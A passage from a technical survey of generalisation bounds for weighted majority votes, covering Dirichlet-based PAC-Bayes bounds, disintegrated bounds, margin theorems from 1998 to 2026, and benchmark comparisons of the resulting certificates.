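Here I_½ is the regularised incomplete beta function at ½, which standard numerical libraries include. Averaging it over the examples gives the exact average training error of the votes without sampling any votes. The code must handle unanimous examples separately, because r or s is zero for them. With more than two labels, a vote can be right with less than half the weight, so the formula gives an upper limit on its error and the bound remains valid.

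When r and s are whole numbers, I_½(r, s) is the probability of at least r heads in r + s − 1 fair coin tosses. Suppose two of five voters are wrong and all parameters are 1. Then r = 3 and s = 2, and the chance of at least three heads in four tosses is 5/16. The vote with the mean weights is right on this example, but a drawn vote errs with probability 0.31. That probability falls to 0.076 when all parameters are 10, and to about 4 in a million when they are 100.

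If the parameters are all close to zero, each drawn vote puts nearly all its weight on one voter, and the stochastic vote's average error is that of the ordinary Gibbs classifier, 0.20 in the running example. If the parameters are large, the drawn votes behave like the vote with the mean weights, whose error is 0.10. If 72% of the weight is wrong on a tenth of the examples and 14% is wrong on the rest, as in the binomial-bound calculation, parameters that sum to 100 are enough to bring the average vote error to 0.10, to four decimal places.

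### The KL divergence grows with the number of voters

For a Dirichlet prior with parameters β_j, whose sum is β₀, the KL divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = ln Γ(α₀) − Σ ln Γ(α_j) − ln Γ(β₀) + Σ ln Γ(β_j) + Σ (α_j − β_j)(ψ(α_j) − ψ(α₀)),

where Γ is the gamma function and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm.

Suppose that all prior parameters are 1 and that training raises half of them to 1.5 and lowers the other half to 0.5. The favoured voters then have three times the mean weight of the others. The KL divergence is 0.274·N, while for the same mean weights as a distribution over single voters it is 0.13 for any N. With an average vote error of 0.10 and an average voter error of 0.20 on the 10,000 examples:

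| Voters N | KL divergence between Dirichlet distributions | Bound on the average error of the votes | Factor-two bound from single voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 0.127 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 274 | 0.186 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 2,742 | 0.437 | 0.43 |

Drawing whole votes thus loses much of the advantage of PAC-Bayes for large votes, because the penalty grows in proportion to N, as it does in the union bound over subsets of voters. The penalty is still zero if the weights stay at the prior, unlike the penalty in a VC bound.

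Making the votes less random also increases the KL divergence. Raising all 100 parameters from 1 to 10 leaves the mean weights equal but gives a KL divergence of 76. A posterior that always gave the same weight vector would have an infinite KL divergence.

Zantedeschi and colleagues point out that the bound also doesn't account for redundancy among the voters. Suppose we replace each of the 100 voters with two identical copies, each with half of the original's prior and posterior parameters. By the aggregation property, the drawn votes have the same distribution as before, but the KL divergence rises from 27 to 44, and the bound from 0.127 to 0.133. Zantedeschi and colleagues recommend learning a limited number of good voters from data instead of covering the input space with many weak ones.

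### Self-bounding training

Since the average vote error and the KL divergence are smooth functions of α, one can choose α by minimising the bound with gradient descent:

1. Fix the voters and the prior parameters β, and record which voters are wrong on each example.
2. Choose starting values for α. Zantedeschi and her co-authors drew each one uniformly between 0.01 and 2.
3. Take a batch of examples, compute r and s for each one and average I_½(r, s) over the batch.
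4. Put this average and the KL divergence into the bound. The result is the objective.
5. Change α a little in the direction that lowers the objective, keeping every parameter positive. Repeat from step 3 with the next batch until the objective stops improving.
6. Recompute the bound on all m examples, counting actual mistakes. Only this value is a certificate.

Step 4 should divide the penalty by m. In the running example, dividing by the batch size of 1,024 instead would make the penalty about ten times too large and keep α too close to the prior.

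The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to α_j is

(α_j − β_j) ψ′(α_j) − (α₀ − β₀) ψ′(α₀).

The formula in the 2021 paper has α_j − β_j in the second term as well, so it leaves out the effect of α_j on the other voters' terms. Automatic differentiation avoids this error. A wrong gradient can make the vote worse, but the certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for every α.

The derivative of the incomplete beta function is slow to compute. It is faster to draw a few weight vectors at each step and average the errors of their votes. A vote's error on an example jumps from 0 to 1 at W = ½ and has no useful gradient, so training uses a steep smooth curve instead, 1/(1 + e^(−100(W − ½))). This curve is 0.12 at W = 0.48 and 0.88 at W = 0.52, so it can be lower than the actual error, which is one reason for step 6. On two-moons, a single draw per step did as well as the exact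 formula once there were more than about 100 training examples.

The KL divergence also keeps the parameters from growing without limit. In a test with four stumps and 50 examples, minimising the training error alone made the parameters diverge, because the drawn votes became increasingly concentrated around the best one. Minimising the full bound made the parameters converge to finite values.

The certificate holds for all posteriors at once, so no validation set is needed to decide when to stop or which of several runs to keep. However, trying several values of the prior's parameter β and keeping the best requires dividing δ among them. Small values of β, which favour votes dominated by a few voters, generally worked better on a protein dataset, while larger values did on MNIST.

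Minimising the right quantity doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote. When Zantedeschi and colleagues added noise to the two-moons inputs, the test errors of their method and of the binomial method rose fastest. They suspect this is because the error count doesn't distinguish narrow wins from wide ones.

### Certifying the mean vote

Like the Gibbs classifier, the stochastic majority vote can give the same input different labels on different occasions. Bastian and colleagues consider this unacceptable in medical diagnosis, for example, because a patient needs one reproducible answer. Biggs and co-authors certify a fixed vote through its margins, as the next section explains. Three other methods certify a fixed vote without using margins.

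The simplest is to use the mean weights α_j/α₀ and double the bound. If the mean vote errs on an example, then s is at least r, so a drawn vote has at least an even chance of erring there too. Hence

true error of the mean vote ≤ 2 × average true error of the drawn votes.

The probability is only over the draw of the sample, and the bound holds for all posteriors at once. In the example with weights in a ratio of three to one, the bound for 100 voters is 0.254, lower than both the factor-two bound from single voters and the second-order bound (about 0.32). But the KL divergence between Dirichlet distributions grows with N, and at 1,000 voters the bound is 0.372, higher than the second-order bound.

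Doubling makes the bound much looser than necessary here. With 100 or more voters, the drawn votes in the running example almost always agree with the mean vote, so their average error is nearly the same as the mean vote's error. The factor of two allows for a posterior whose votes are evenly split wherever the mean vote errs.

### Certifying one drawn vote

Instead of the mean vote, one can draw a single weight vector from the posterior after training and use it for every prediction. Bounds for a single drawn classifier are called disintegrated bounds, and they go back to work by Catoni and by Blanchard and Fleuret in 2007. Bastian and colleagues applied two of them to voting weights in September 2026. The first builds on a theorem of Rivasplata and co-authors from 2020. With probability at least 1 − δ,

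true error of the drawn vote ≤ kl⁻¹(its training error, [ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(2√m/δ)]/m),

where Q(w) and P(w) are the posterior and prior densities at the drawn weights.

The proof is a small change to the earlier one. Consider the quantity

(P(w)/Q(w)) · e^(m·kl(training error‖true error)).

Averaging it over weights drawn from Q cancels Q(w) and leaves the average of the exponential over the prior. Its average over samples is at most 2√m, as before. By Markov's inequality, the quantity exceeds 2√m/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

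Here the probability is over both the sample and the draw of the weights. The bound can fail because of a misleading sample or an unlucky draw, with a total probability of at most δ. It now covers only the posterior that one training procedure, chosen in advance, produces from the sample, rather than all posteriors at once. Fixing the random seed beforehand makes the procedure deterministic, as the theorem requires. Drawing several votes and keeping the best means dividing δ among them.

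For Dirichlet distributions,

ln(Q(w)/P(w)) = ln B(β) − ln B(α) + Σ (α_j − β_j) ln w_j, with B(α) = Γ(α₁)⋯Γ(α_N)/Γ(α₀).

Its average over draws is exactly the KL divergence, so on average the penalty is the same as for the stochastic vote. In the example with 100 voters, it averages 27, with a standard deviation of 8.6. If the drawn vote has a training error of 0.10, a typical certificate lies between 0.124 and 0.131. When the parameters are very small, a computer can round weights to zero, which makes ln w_j infinite. It is safer to draw the logarithms of the weights directly.

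The dependence on the draw makes this bound awkward to minimise. The second bound avoids the problem by using the Rényi divergence, which compares the whole distributions. For a number λ above 1, it is

D_λ(Q‖P) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln(average over w drawn from P of (Q(w)/P(w))^λ).

It approaches the KL divergence as λ falls to 1 and increases with λ. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, proved the general theorem. Applied to votes, it replaces the second argument of the inverse kl by

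[D_λ(Q‖P) + ((2λ − 1)/(λ − 1)) · ln(2/δ) + ln(2√m)]/m.

The proof uses Markov's inequality twice, once for the draw of the weights and once for the sample, and allows each a failure probability of δ/2. This makes the term for δ larger. With λ = 1.5, the value Bastian and his co-authors use, the term is 4·ln 40 = 14.8, compared with ln 20 = 3.0 in the density-ratio version. The divergence increases by even more, from 27 to 53 in the example with 100 voters.

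| Voters N | Mean vote, factor two | One drawn vote, average density ratio | One drawn vote, Rényi with λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.254 | 0.127 | 0.140 |
| 1,000 | 0.372 | 0.186 | 0.227 |
| 10,000 | 0.874 | 0.437 | 0.589 |

Both disintegrated bounds avoid the factor of two, but their penalties still grow in proportion to N. If the voters come from cross-bounding, the certificate covers the average error of two drawn votes.

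For Dirichlet distributions, the Rényi divergence is finite only if every α_j exceeds β_j(λ − 1)/λ. When λ is 1.5, each voter's posterior parameter must therefore stay above a third of its prior value. Starting values must meet this condition too. With β_j = 0.5, the limit is 0.167, and about 8% of values drawn uniformly between 0.01 and 2 fall below it. With λ = 2, the limit rises to half of β_j, and the divergence in the example above would be infinite because half of the parameters are exactly half of their prior values.

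Training is steadier with the Rényi version. In experiments with neural networks, Viallard and colleagues found the density ratio harder to minimise because it varies so much from draw to draw. Training with either version follows the procedure above, except that each step evaluates only one freshly drawn vote and the certificate is for a final vote drawn after training. The density-ratio theorem allows any training procedure, so one can also minimise the Rényi bound and then certify the drawn vote with the density-ratio bound. To report the lower of the two certificates, one must compute each with δ/2 in place of δ.

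### Certifying a chosen vote

A randomly drawn vote may not be the one people want to use. Leblanc and Germain start from a vote that the user chooses and compare it with the votes drawn from Q. The relation that earlier measured the loss in the factor-two bound also holds here:

error of the chosen vote = (average error of the drawn votes − a)/(b − a).

Now a is the drawn votes' average error on inputs that the chosen vote gets right, and b is their average error on inputs that it gets wrong. The two must differ. The PAC-Bayes theorem gives an upper bound on the drawn votes' overall average error, so the remaining step is to find lower bounds on a and b.

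The version for votes fixed in advance estimates a and b from the examples. This takes three PAC-Bayes bounds that share δ, and the estimate of b is imprecise if the vote makes few mistakes. This version is of little use for getting an upper bound, because the simpler hold-out bound also applies to such a vote.

For a vote learned from the examples, the lower limits have to hold with certainty. Leblanc and Germain take the vote whose weights are the posterior's parameters, which for a Dirichlet distribution is the mean vote. The limit for a is zero. The limit for b is the smallest share of the weight that the wrong voters can hold when the vote errs. This share is at least one half, and it is larger if the weights can't be split evenly. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the smallest share that reaches one half is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. If Q draws single voters with these probabilities, b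 is at least 0.60, and the factor of two falls to 1/0.60 = 1.67.

With a Dirichlet posterior the gain can be larger. If there are three voters with a parameter of 10 each, at least two of them are wrong whenever the mean vote errs. A drawn vote then errs with probability at least I_½(10, 20) = 0.97, so the mean vote's error rate is at most 1.03 times the expected error rate of a drawn vote. For a distribution over single voters with the same weights, the factor is 1.5.

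This advantage tends to disappear as the number of voters grows. A hundred equal voters can split evenly, so the factor is exactly 2. If their weights are unequal, there are more than 10³⁰ ways to divide them, and some division is almost even unless a few voters dominate. The KL divergence depends on N as before, so it usually grows much faster for Dirichlet distributions than for distributions over single voters.

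The probability is only over the draw of the sample, and the bound holds for all posteriors at once, because the limits on a and b are deterministic. The weights can therefore be adjusted after training without changing δ. Leblanc and Germain set small weights to zero, shift weight from small to large ones and rescale the parameters, as long as each change lowers the bound. These changes push the vote away from an even split, often by concentrating the weight on fewer voters.

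They also derive a version for two labels in which the weights have Gaussian distributions with unit variance. These weights can be negative, so a vote drawn from these distributions has some chance of being wrong even if all voters are right. The lower limit on a is therefore also above zero.

Finding the most even division of a set of weights is called the partition problem. It is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but in these experiments the solver took only about an eighth of a second on the dataset with the most voters, 1,250, and about 50 seconds in a test with 100,000. The solution must be exact, because missing the most even division overstates b and can make the certificate false. If the solver can't confirm that it has found the best division, the safe value for b is one half, which brings back the factor of two.

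## Bounds based on the margin of the vote

The factor of two for the mean vote is usually larger than necessary. If a vote mostly wins or loses by a wide margin, small changes in its weights rarely change its labels, which can allow a tighter bound. The margin on an example is the weight behind the correct label minus the largest weight behind any wrong label. It is 1 if all voters are right and −1 if they all choose the same wrong label. The vote is right if the margin is positive.

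With two labels, the margin is 1 − 2W, where W is the share of the weight on the wrong label. The voters in the running example err 20% of the time on average, so the average margin is 0.60. As in the binomial-bound calculation, suppose that 72% of the weight is wrong on 10% of the examples and 14% is wrong on the rest. The margins are then −0.44 and 0.72, so 10% of the examples have a margin below any threshold between 0 and 0.72.

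### The theorem of 1998

Suppose the voters come from a finite list of N classifiers, fixed without the examples. Training may select any of them and weight them in any way. Schapire and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every vote with two labels satisfies

true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + 2e^(−kθ²/8) + √([k ln N + ln(k(k + 1)²/δ)]/(2m))

for all θ > 0 and all whole numbers k ≥ 1 at once.

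The number k comes from the proof, which approximates the vote with a small random sample of its voters. The sample consists of k voters drawn with replacement, each with probability equal to its weight, and each gets one vote. On any example, the margin of the sample's vote is the average of k independent values of +1 or −1, and its expected value is the margin of the original vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample's margin exceeds the original margin by more than θ/2 with probability at most e^(−kθ²/8), and the same bound applies to the probability that it falls more than θ/2 below.

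1. If the original vote errs on a new example, its margin is at most 0. The small vote's margin is then at most θ/2, except with probability e^(−kθ²/8).
2. There are at most N^k small votes. A union bound over them, and over the k + 1 thresholds that matter, limits how far the share of new examples with a margin of at most θ/2 can exceed the share of training examples. This gives the square root.
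3. If the small vote's margin on a training example is at most θ/2, the original vote's margin is at most θ, again except with probability e^(−kθ²/8).

Combining the three steps gives the theorem. Only the k draws enter the union bound, and the margin determines how many draws are needed to approximate the original vote well. Neither the size of the original vote nor the number of boosting rounds appears in the bound.

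In the running example with θ = 0.7, the best k is about 80, and the bound is 0.283 for 1,000 available voters and 0.349 for a million. The VC bound for 1,000 fixed voters was 0.73. But the margins in this example are large. If 10% of the examples had a margin of at most 0.2 and the rest were only slightly above that, k would have to be about 660 and the bound for 1,000 voters would be 0.65. Schapire and his co-authors plotted the bound for a million voters and thresholds of at most ½, and found that it becomes meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples.

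For voters from an infinite class, the theorem's bound also depends on the VC dimension d of the class the voters come from, not of the votes. The term k ln N becomes k·d·ln(em²/d), and the numerator grows by another 9.4. For stumps on one variable (d = 2) and θ = 0.7, the bound is 0.487, however many stumps training combines. Counting the labellings directly gives a VC bound that is lower than this for up to 54 stumps and higher for 55 or more. For trees with 1,000 leaves, d is at least 1,000 and the margin bound is also vacuous.

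The margin bound explains the letter experiment better than the VC bound does. After five rounds of boosting, 7.7% of the training examples still had a margin below 0.5. After 100 rounds none did, which fits the fall in test error over the same rounds. Boosting raised these small margins partly by reducing the large ones, so no margin in the final vote came close to 1. With bagging, up to half of the examples had a margin of 1.

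AdaBoost makes the margins grow when every rule it receives has a weighted error of at most ½ − η. For any θ below η, the share of training examples with a margin of at most θ then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. In the earlier example with weighted errors of 40%, η is 0.1, and every margin is above 0.05 after 922 rounds, twice the number needed for zero training error.

### The dispute over the smallest margin

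In 1999, Breiman tested whether larger margins make votes more accurate. He designed arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost that lowers each new rule's voting weight by an amount that depends on the smallest margin so far. If the rules are good enough, the smallest margin converges to the largest value possible. Breiman also proved a bound for votes whose margins all exceed θ, with a penalty of order ln m · ln N/(θ²m) instead of the square root of that quantity. By this theory, arc-gv should have beaten AdaBoost. It produced larger margins on nearly all examples, but its test error was almost always higher.

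Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and decision trees pruned to 16 leaves, as Breiman's had been. They confirmed his result, but noticed that arc-gv's trees were deeper:

| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
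|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| Ionosphere | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Splice | 3.2% | 3.5% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.7 | 7.1 |

Deeper trees base each label on a longer chain of tests, and Reyzin and Schapire argued that arc-gv in effect chooses from a larger class of trees. The margin theorem allows for this because its penalty depends on both the class and the margins. Reyzin and Schapire also measured how much individual trees overfitted. On all five datasets, the gap between test and training error was larger for arc-gv's trees than for AdaBoost's. On the breast cancer dataset, for example, it was 4.1 percentage points for arc-gv and 3.5 for AdaBoost.

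Depth is only a partial explanation. On the digits 1 and 7, the trees were almost equally deep, yet arc-gv's error was nearly twice AdaBoost's. Depth also has little effect on the theorem's bound. A tree with 16 leaves can have about 9.7 million shapes, so restricting the shape can lower ln N by at most 16. Choosing the 15 splits contributes about 96 on the digit images, which have 196 pixels with three possible cutoffs each. Fixing the shape completely would therefore shrink the square root by only about 7%.

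Using decision stumps makes the comparison fairer, because all stumps are equally complex. After 100 rounds, AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five datasets, mostly by small amounts. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five, but its average margin was far lower on all of them (for example, 0.07 instead of 0.27 on breast cancer). The 1998 theorem depends on how many examples have small margins, and the minimum margin alone gives little information about that.

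This left Breiman's theoretical point that the smallest margin gives the sharper bound. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, answered it with a bound that uses the same quantities as the 1998 theorem but is sharper than Breiman's under mild conditions. If L is the share of training examples with a margin below θ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all θ at once,

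true error ≤ L + √(3μL/m) + (7μ + 3√(3μ))/(3m) + 2/m, with μ = (8/θ²) · ln m · ln(2N) + ln(2N/δ).

The improvement comes from the variance. If few examples have small margins, L and the variance of the count are both close to zero, so the second term nearly vanishes. The rest of the bound shrinks like ln m/m, as in Breiman's bound, but θ can be larger than the margins of a few examples.

Gao and Zhou call their sharper bound a complete answer to Breiman. It refutes the claim that theory favours the smallest margin, but it doesn't show that margins cause the low test error, because it is only an upper bound. They also point out that the average margin, which Reyzin and Schapire had suggested as a measure, doesn't determine the error rate by itself. Three votes can have the same average margin but error rates of one half, one third and zero.

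A bound with a better rate can still have a higher value. In the running example with 1,000 voters and θ = 0.7, Gao and Zhou's formula gives 0.56, while the 1998 theorem gives 0.283. Another of Gao and Zhou's bounds, which uses the inverse kl, gives 0.39. Their formula gives the lower value when there are more data and fewer small margins. With 100,000 examples that all have a margin above 0.7, it gives 0.034 and the 1998 theorem gives 0.064.

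### The rates settled in 2025 and 2026

Later papers studied how much such bounds can still improve. The table omits the δ terms, which are of order ln(1/δ)/m or its square root. L is the fraction of training examples with margin at most θ.

| Bound | Voters | Order of the amount added to L | Constants known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schapire and colleagues | N available | √A, with A = ln m · ln N/(θ²m) | yes |
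| Gao and Zhou | N available | √(L·A) + A | yes |
| Larsen and Schalburg | N available | √(L · ln(e/L) · ln N/(θ²m)) + ln(θ²m/ln N) · ln N/(θ²m) | no |
| Høgsgaard and Larsen | class of VC dimension d | √(L·B) + B, with B = d · ln x · (ln ln x)²/(θ²m) and x = θ²m/d | no |
| Høgsgaard | class of VC dimension d, L = 0 | d · ln(θ²m/d)/(θ²m) | no |

For a finite list of voters, the best possible margin bound is now known, apart from constants and extremely large samples. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, replaced the factor ln m under the root with ln(e/L). The new bound matches a lower bound that Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen proved in 2020, which shows that for suitable learning problems, some vote with the given margins has an error of this order. Larsen and Schalburg's proof draws small votes at random,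 as the 1998 proof does, but it subtracts the cases in which the random draw changes the comparison in a favourable direction, which the 1998 proof ignores. With 10,000 examples and L = 0.10, the new factor makes the first term about 1.7 times smaller, if the constants are equal.

For infinite classes, *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025) removes nearly a whole logarithmic factor from Gao and Zhou's bound. The proof replaces the votes with a finite set of approximations. Capping margins at the threshold keeps this set small, and is possible because this kind of bound doesn't depend on how far a margin exceeds the threshold.

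In *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, Høgsgaard (2026) proved that the remaining factor (ln ln x)² disappears when every training margin exceeds θ. The proof changes the classical VC argument by making the second sample much smaller than the training sample and considering the event that the vote is wrong on all of it. In that event, every margin in the two samples combined is either above θ or at most 0. Because of this gap, the number of points that the votes can divide in every possible way is at most of order d/θ², however many voters there are, and a random split of the combined points rarely puts only misclassified points into the small sample. The idea came out of work with ChatGPT 5.5, which Høgsgaard credits with a significant contribution.

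For AdaBoost this settles the rate. If every rule has a weighted error of at most ½ − η and there are at least ln m/η² rounds, all training margins exceed η/2, and the true error is at most of order

d · ln(mη²/d)/(mη²) + ln(1/δ)/m.

An earlier lower bound shows that AdaBoost can do this badly over a wide range of d, η and m. Other methods can do better by the logarithmic factor. For example, Høgsgaard and Larsen train AdaBoost on three separate samples and take a majority vote of the three resulting classifiers. Their guarantee covers the average error over possible samples, not the error at a given confidence.

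None of these three theorems can guarantee a numerical error bound for a particular vote, because each contains constants with no stated value. Høgsgaard's proof has an explicit factor of 10, but the constant that multiplies d/θ² comes from a standard theorem that the paper quotes without giving the constant's value. Setting the unknown constants to 1 would give attractive figures, but they would not be guaranteed bounds on the error.

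### The Dirichlet margin bound

Biggs, Zantedeschi and Guedj (2022), in *On Margins and Generalisation for Voting Classifiers*, replaced the small random votes with votes that have random weights. Their bound has explicit constants and covers any number of labels. They define the margin as half the usual difference, so it lies between −½ and ½. Below, γ is a threshold on this scale, so γ = 0.1 corresponds to θ = 0.2.

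Take a vote with weights w and the Dirichlet distribution with parameters K·w₁, …, K·w_N, where the concentration K > 0 sets how closely the draws stay to their mean w. For a γ and a Dirichlet prior fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, all weights w and all K satisfy

true error ≤ kl⁻¹(L + c, [KL + ln(2√m/δ)]/m) + c, with c = e^(−(K+1)γ²).

L is the share of training examples on which the vote's half-scale margin is at most γ, and KL is the divergence between the Dirichlet distribution around w and the prior. The correction c appears twice in the bound. The bound applies to the vote with weights w itself, without a random draw or a factor of two.

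The proof has the same three steps as the 1998 proof. First, if the vote errs on a new example, a drawn vote has a half-scale margin above γ/2 with probability at most c. Second, the PAC-Bayes theorem links the drawn votes' margins on new examples to their margins on the training examples. Third, if the vote's margin on a training example is above γ, a drawn vote's margin on that example is at most γ/2 with probability at most c.

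The correction doesn't depend on N. On a given example, only three total weights matter: the weight on the correct label, the weight on its strongest rival and the remaining weight. By the aggregation property, these three sums also have a Dirichlet distribution with concentration K. A known inequality for such distributions limits how far the difference between the first two can deviate from its mean, and this limit involves only K.

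A second version of the bound replaces L with the average margin loss of the drawn votes on the training examples. Its only correction term is e^(−4(K+1)γ²), which is outside the inverse kl. With two labels, an incomplete beta function gives the average exactly, so gradient descent can minimise this version. Biggs and colleagues found that training sometimes stopped at a poor local minimum when the voters were stumps.

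### Equal weights

The effect of N is easiest to see for a vote with equal weights and a prior whose parameters are all 1. With K = N, the Dirichlet distribution around w is the prior itself. The KL divergence is then zero and the correction is e^(−(N+1)γ²). Suppose that γ is 0.1 and that 10% of the 10,000 training examples have a half-scale margin of at most 0.1:

| Voters N | Correction with K = N | Bound with K = N | Bound with the best K |
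|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | above 1 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.141 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.113 | 0.113 |

With K = N, adding voters turns a vacuous bound into one close to the hold-out bound of 0.1075, provided the margins do not shrink. The bound improves because a uniform draw of 1,000 weights almost always produces a vote that behaves like the equal-weight vote, while a uniform draw of ten weights often lets two or three voters dominate. The VC bound for fixed voters gets worse as voters are added, rising from 0.35 for 100 voters to 0.73 for 1,000.

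The last column changes this comparison slightly. The theorem allows any K, and with few voters a higher concentration can be worth the increase in KL divergence. For ten voters, K = 900 gives a divergence of only 16.6. For 100 voters, K = 700 gives 59.8. So the bound does not always improve with more voters, and in this example it is worse for 100 voters than for ten or 1,000.

Entering the usual margin of 0.2 as γ is an easy mistake, and for N = 100 it would make the correction 0.018 instead of 0.36. The value of γ also has to be fixed in advance, so Biggs and colleagues divide δ by 1,000 in order to try 1,000 values. This raises the bound for 1,000 voters from 0.113 to 0.117.

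### Unequal weights

An equal-weight vote of fixed voters doesn't need any of this, since the hold-out bound covers it. The margin bounds become useful once the data determine the weights. Take the earlier case in which training gives half of the voters three times the weight of the others, with the running example's margins and θ = 0.7:

| Voters N | Theorem of 1998 | Dirichlet margin bound, K = N | Random draws with KL divergence |
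|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.254 | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| 1,000 | 0.283 | 0.186 | 0.123 |
| 10,000 | 0.308 | 0.437 | 0.123 |

The correction is negligible at such wide margins, so the Dirichlet values are half the earlier factor-two bounds for the mean vote, but they still grow with N. Choosing a better K lowers them only a little, for example from 0.186 to about 0.178 for 1,000 voters.

The last column comes from an intermediate step in the appendix of Biggs and colleagues' paper. It keeps the 1998 idea of drawing k voters, but applies the PAC-Bayes theorem instead of the union bound. For a k and θ fixed in advance,

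true error ≤ kl⁻¹(L + c, [k · KL(w‖uniform) + ln(2√m/δ)]/m) + c, with c = e^(−kθ²/8).

The KL divergence is between distributions over single voters, and for these weights it is 0.13 whatever N is. The table uses k = 120. Biggs and colleagues then replace the divergence with its maximum, ln N, which gives a bound of 0.288 for 1,000 voters. Keeping the divergence never loosens the bound, and makes it much tighter when the weights are spread out.

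With smaller margins, the Dirichlet bound can be tighter than the bound from random draws. If the threshold is θ = 0.2 and N is 100, the random draws need k = 1,200 and give a bound of 0.169, while the Dirichlet bound with K = 700 is 0.143. The penalty for the random draws is proportional to k, which has to grow like 1/θ². The penalty for concentrating a Dirichlet distribution grows only with the logarithm of K, but roughly in proportion to the number of voters. The Dirichlet bound is therefore better suited to votes with few voters and small margins, and the random draws to large votes with clear majorities.

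Biggs and colleagues computed Gao and Zhou's inverse-kl bound, the random-draw bound with ln N, and their own bound for the same votes on five two-label datasets. The two older bounds were often weak or vacuous, while the new one was close to the test error in almost all cases. The exception was the Adult dataset with stumps, where the grid contains 1,476 voters and the new bound beat the others only after a wider search for K brought it down to 0.36. Also, the forests had only ten trees, and a Dirichlet distribution adds little to the bound when there are so few voters.

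The Dirichlet bound also gives no guarantee if any available voter has zero weight, because the KL divergence is then infinite. AdaBoost typically selects a few hundred rules from a much larger class and leaves the others at zero, so the bound can't be used for its votes if the prior covers the whole class. The 1998 theorem and the random-draw bound remain finite in that case.

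## How the bounds compare on classification benchmarks

The running example holds the training errors fixed while the bounds change. In practice, people train a vote by minimising one of the bounds, so each bound produces its own vote. A benchmark therefore needs to report both the bound and the error on separate test data for each method.

### Seven methods on fifteen datasets

Bastian and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset, tested on the other 20% and averaged the results of ten runs, with δ = 0.05. On nine datasets with two labels, the voters were stumps with ten fixed cutoffs for each input variable. On six datasets with more than two labels, the voters were random-forest trees, certified by cross-bounding. Each method minimised its own bound with the same optimiser, for at most 100 passes through the data. The binomial method drew 100 voters.

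The table gives each bound, followed by the test error in brackets. The stochastic vote is the version whose average error has an exact formula, and the single drawn vote is the version with the density-ratio bound.

| Dataset | Factor two | Second order | Binomial | Stochastic vote | Single drawn vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.123 (0.046) | 0.210 (0.046) | 0.114 (0.011) | 0.047 (0.013) | 0.060 (0.019) |
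| Svmguide1 | 0.178 (0.063) | 0.286 (0.063) | 0.223 (0.053) | 0.093 (0.051) | 0.098 (0.054) |
| CodRNA | 0.495 (0.235) | 0.606 (0.229) | 0.362 (0.124) | 0.159 (0.128) | 0.182 (0.147) |
| Adult | 0.469 (0.221) | 0.533 (0.170) | 0.410 (0.162) | 0.248 (0.223) | 0.268 (0.241) |
| Haberman | 0.757 (0.255) | above 1 (0.244) | 0.804 (0.265) | 0.422 (0.267) | 0.515 (0.268) |
| Pendigits | 0.217 (0.083) | 0.174 (0.030) | 0.090 (0.032) | 0.048 (0.034) | 0.051 (0.034) |
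| MNIST | 0.472 (0.224) | 0.448 (0.143) | 0.308 (0.145) | 0.159 (0.149) | 0.160 (0.148) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.532 (0.253) | 0.587 (0.211) | 0.443 (0.213) | 0.226 (0.214) | 0.226 (0.214) |
| Protein | above 1 (0.544) | above 1 (0.635) | above 1 (0.593) | 0.590 (0.548) | 0.592 (0.554) |

The bounds on whole votes are far lower than the three older bounds on every dataset. On MNIST, the second-order, binomial and stochastic methods produce votes with nearly the same test error, but their bounds are 0.448, 0.308 and 0.159 respectively.

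Replacing the stochastic vote with a single drawn vote raises the bound only slightly when there are many examples. The increase is at most 0.003 on the six forest datasets, where the bound applies to the average error of two votes. The largest increase, 0.09, is on Haberman, which has only 306 examples. On Splice, a DNA dataset, the drawn vote has the lower bound, 0.293 compared with 0.321. But the stochastic method's bound there has a standard deviation of 0.23 over the ten runs, so some of those runs must have produced poor votes.

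The Rényi version of the drawn-vote bound was higher than the density-ratio version on all 15 datasets, but training with it was often faster. On Adult, training took 438 seconds with the Rényi version, 603 with the density-ratio version and 1,795 with the exact stochastic method. But on Phishing, the density-ratio version was the slowest of the three.

The method with the lowest bound seldom had the lowest test error. The binomial method had the most accurate vote on seven of the nine two-label datasets, and the second-order method had the most accurate vote on five of the other six datasets. On Adult, the binomial vote had a test error of 16.2%. The drawn vote had a test error of 24.1%, the same as always choosing the more common label, but its bound was lower, at 0.268 compared with 0.410 for the binomial vote.

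The test errors for more than two labels look too high. A forest normally errs on about 3% of MNIST, not 14%. Leblanc and Germain ran similar forests and obtained almost the same second-order bounds, but much lower test errors:

| Dataset | Second-order bound, Bastian and colleagues | Second-order bound, Leblanc and Germain | Test error, Bastian and colleagues | Test error, Leblanc and Germain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
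| Pendigits | 0.174 | 0.171 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| MNIST | 0.448 | 0.447 | 0.143 | 0.044 |
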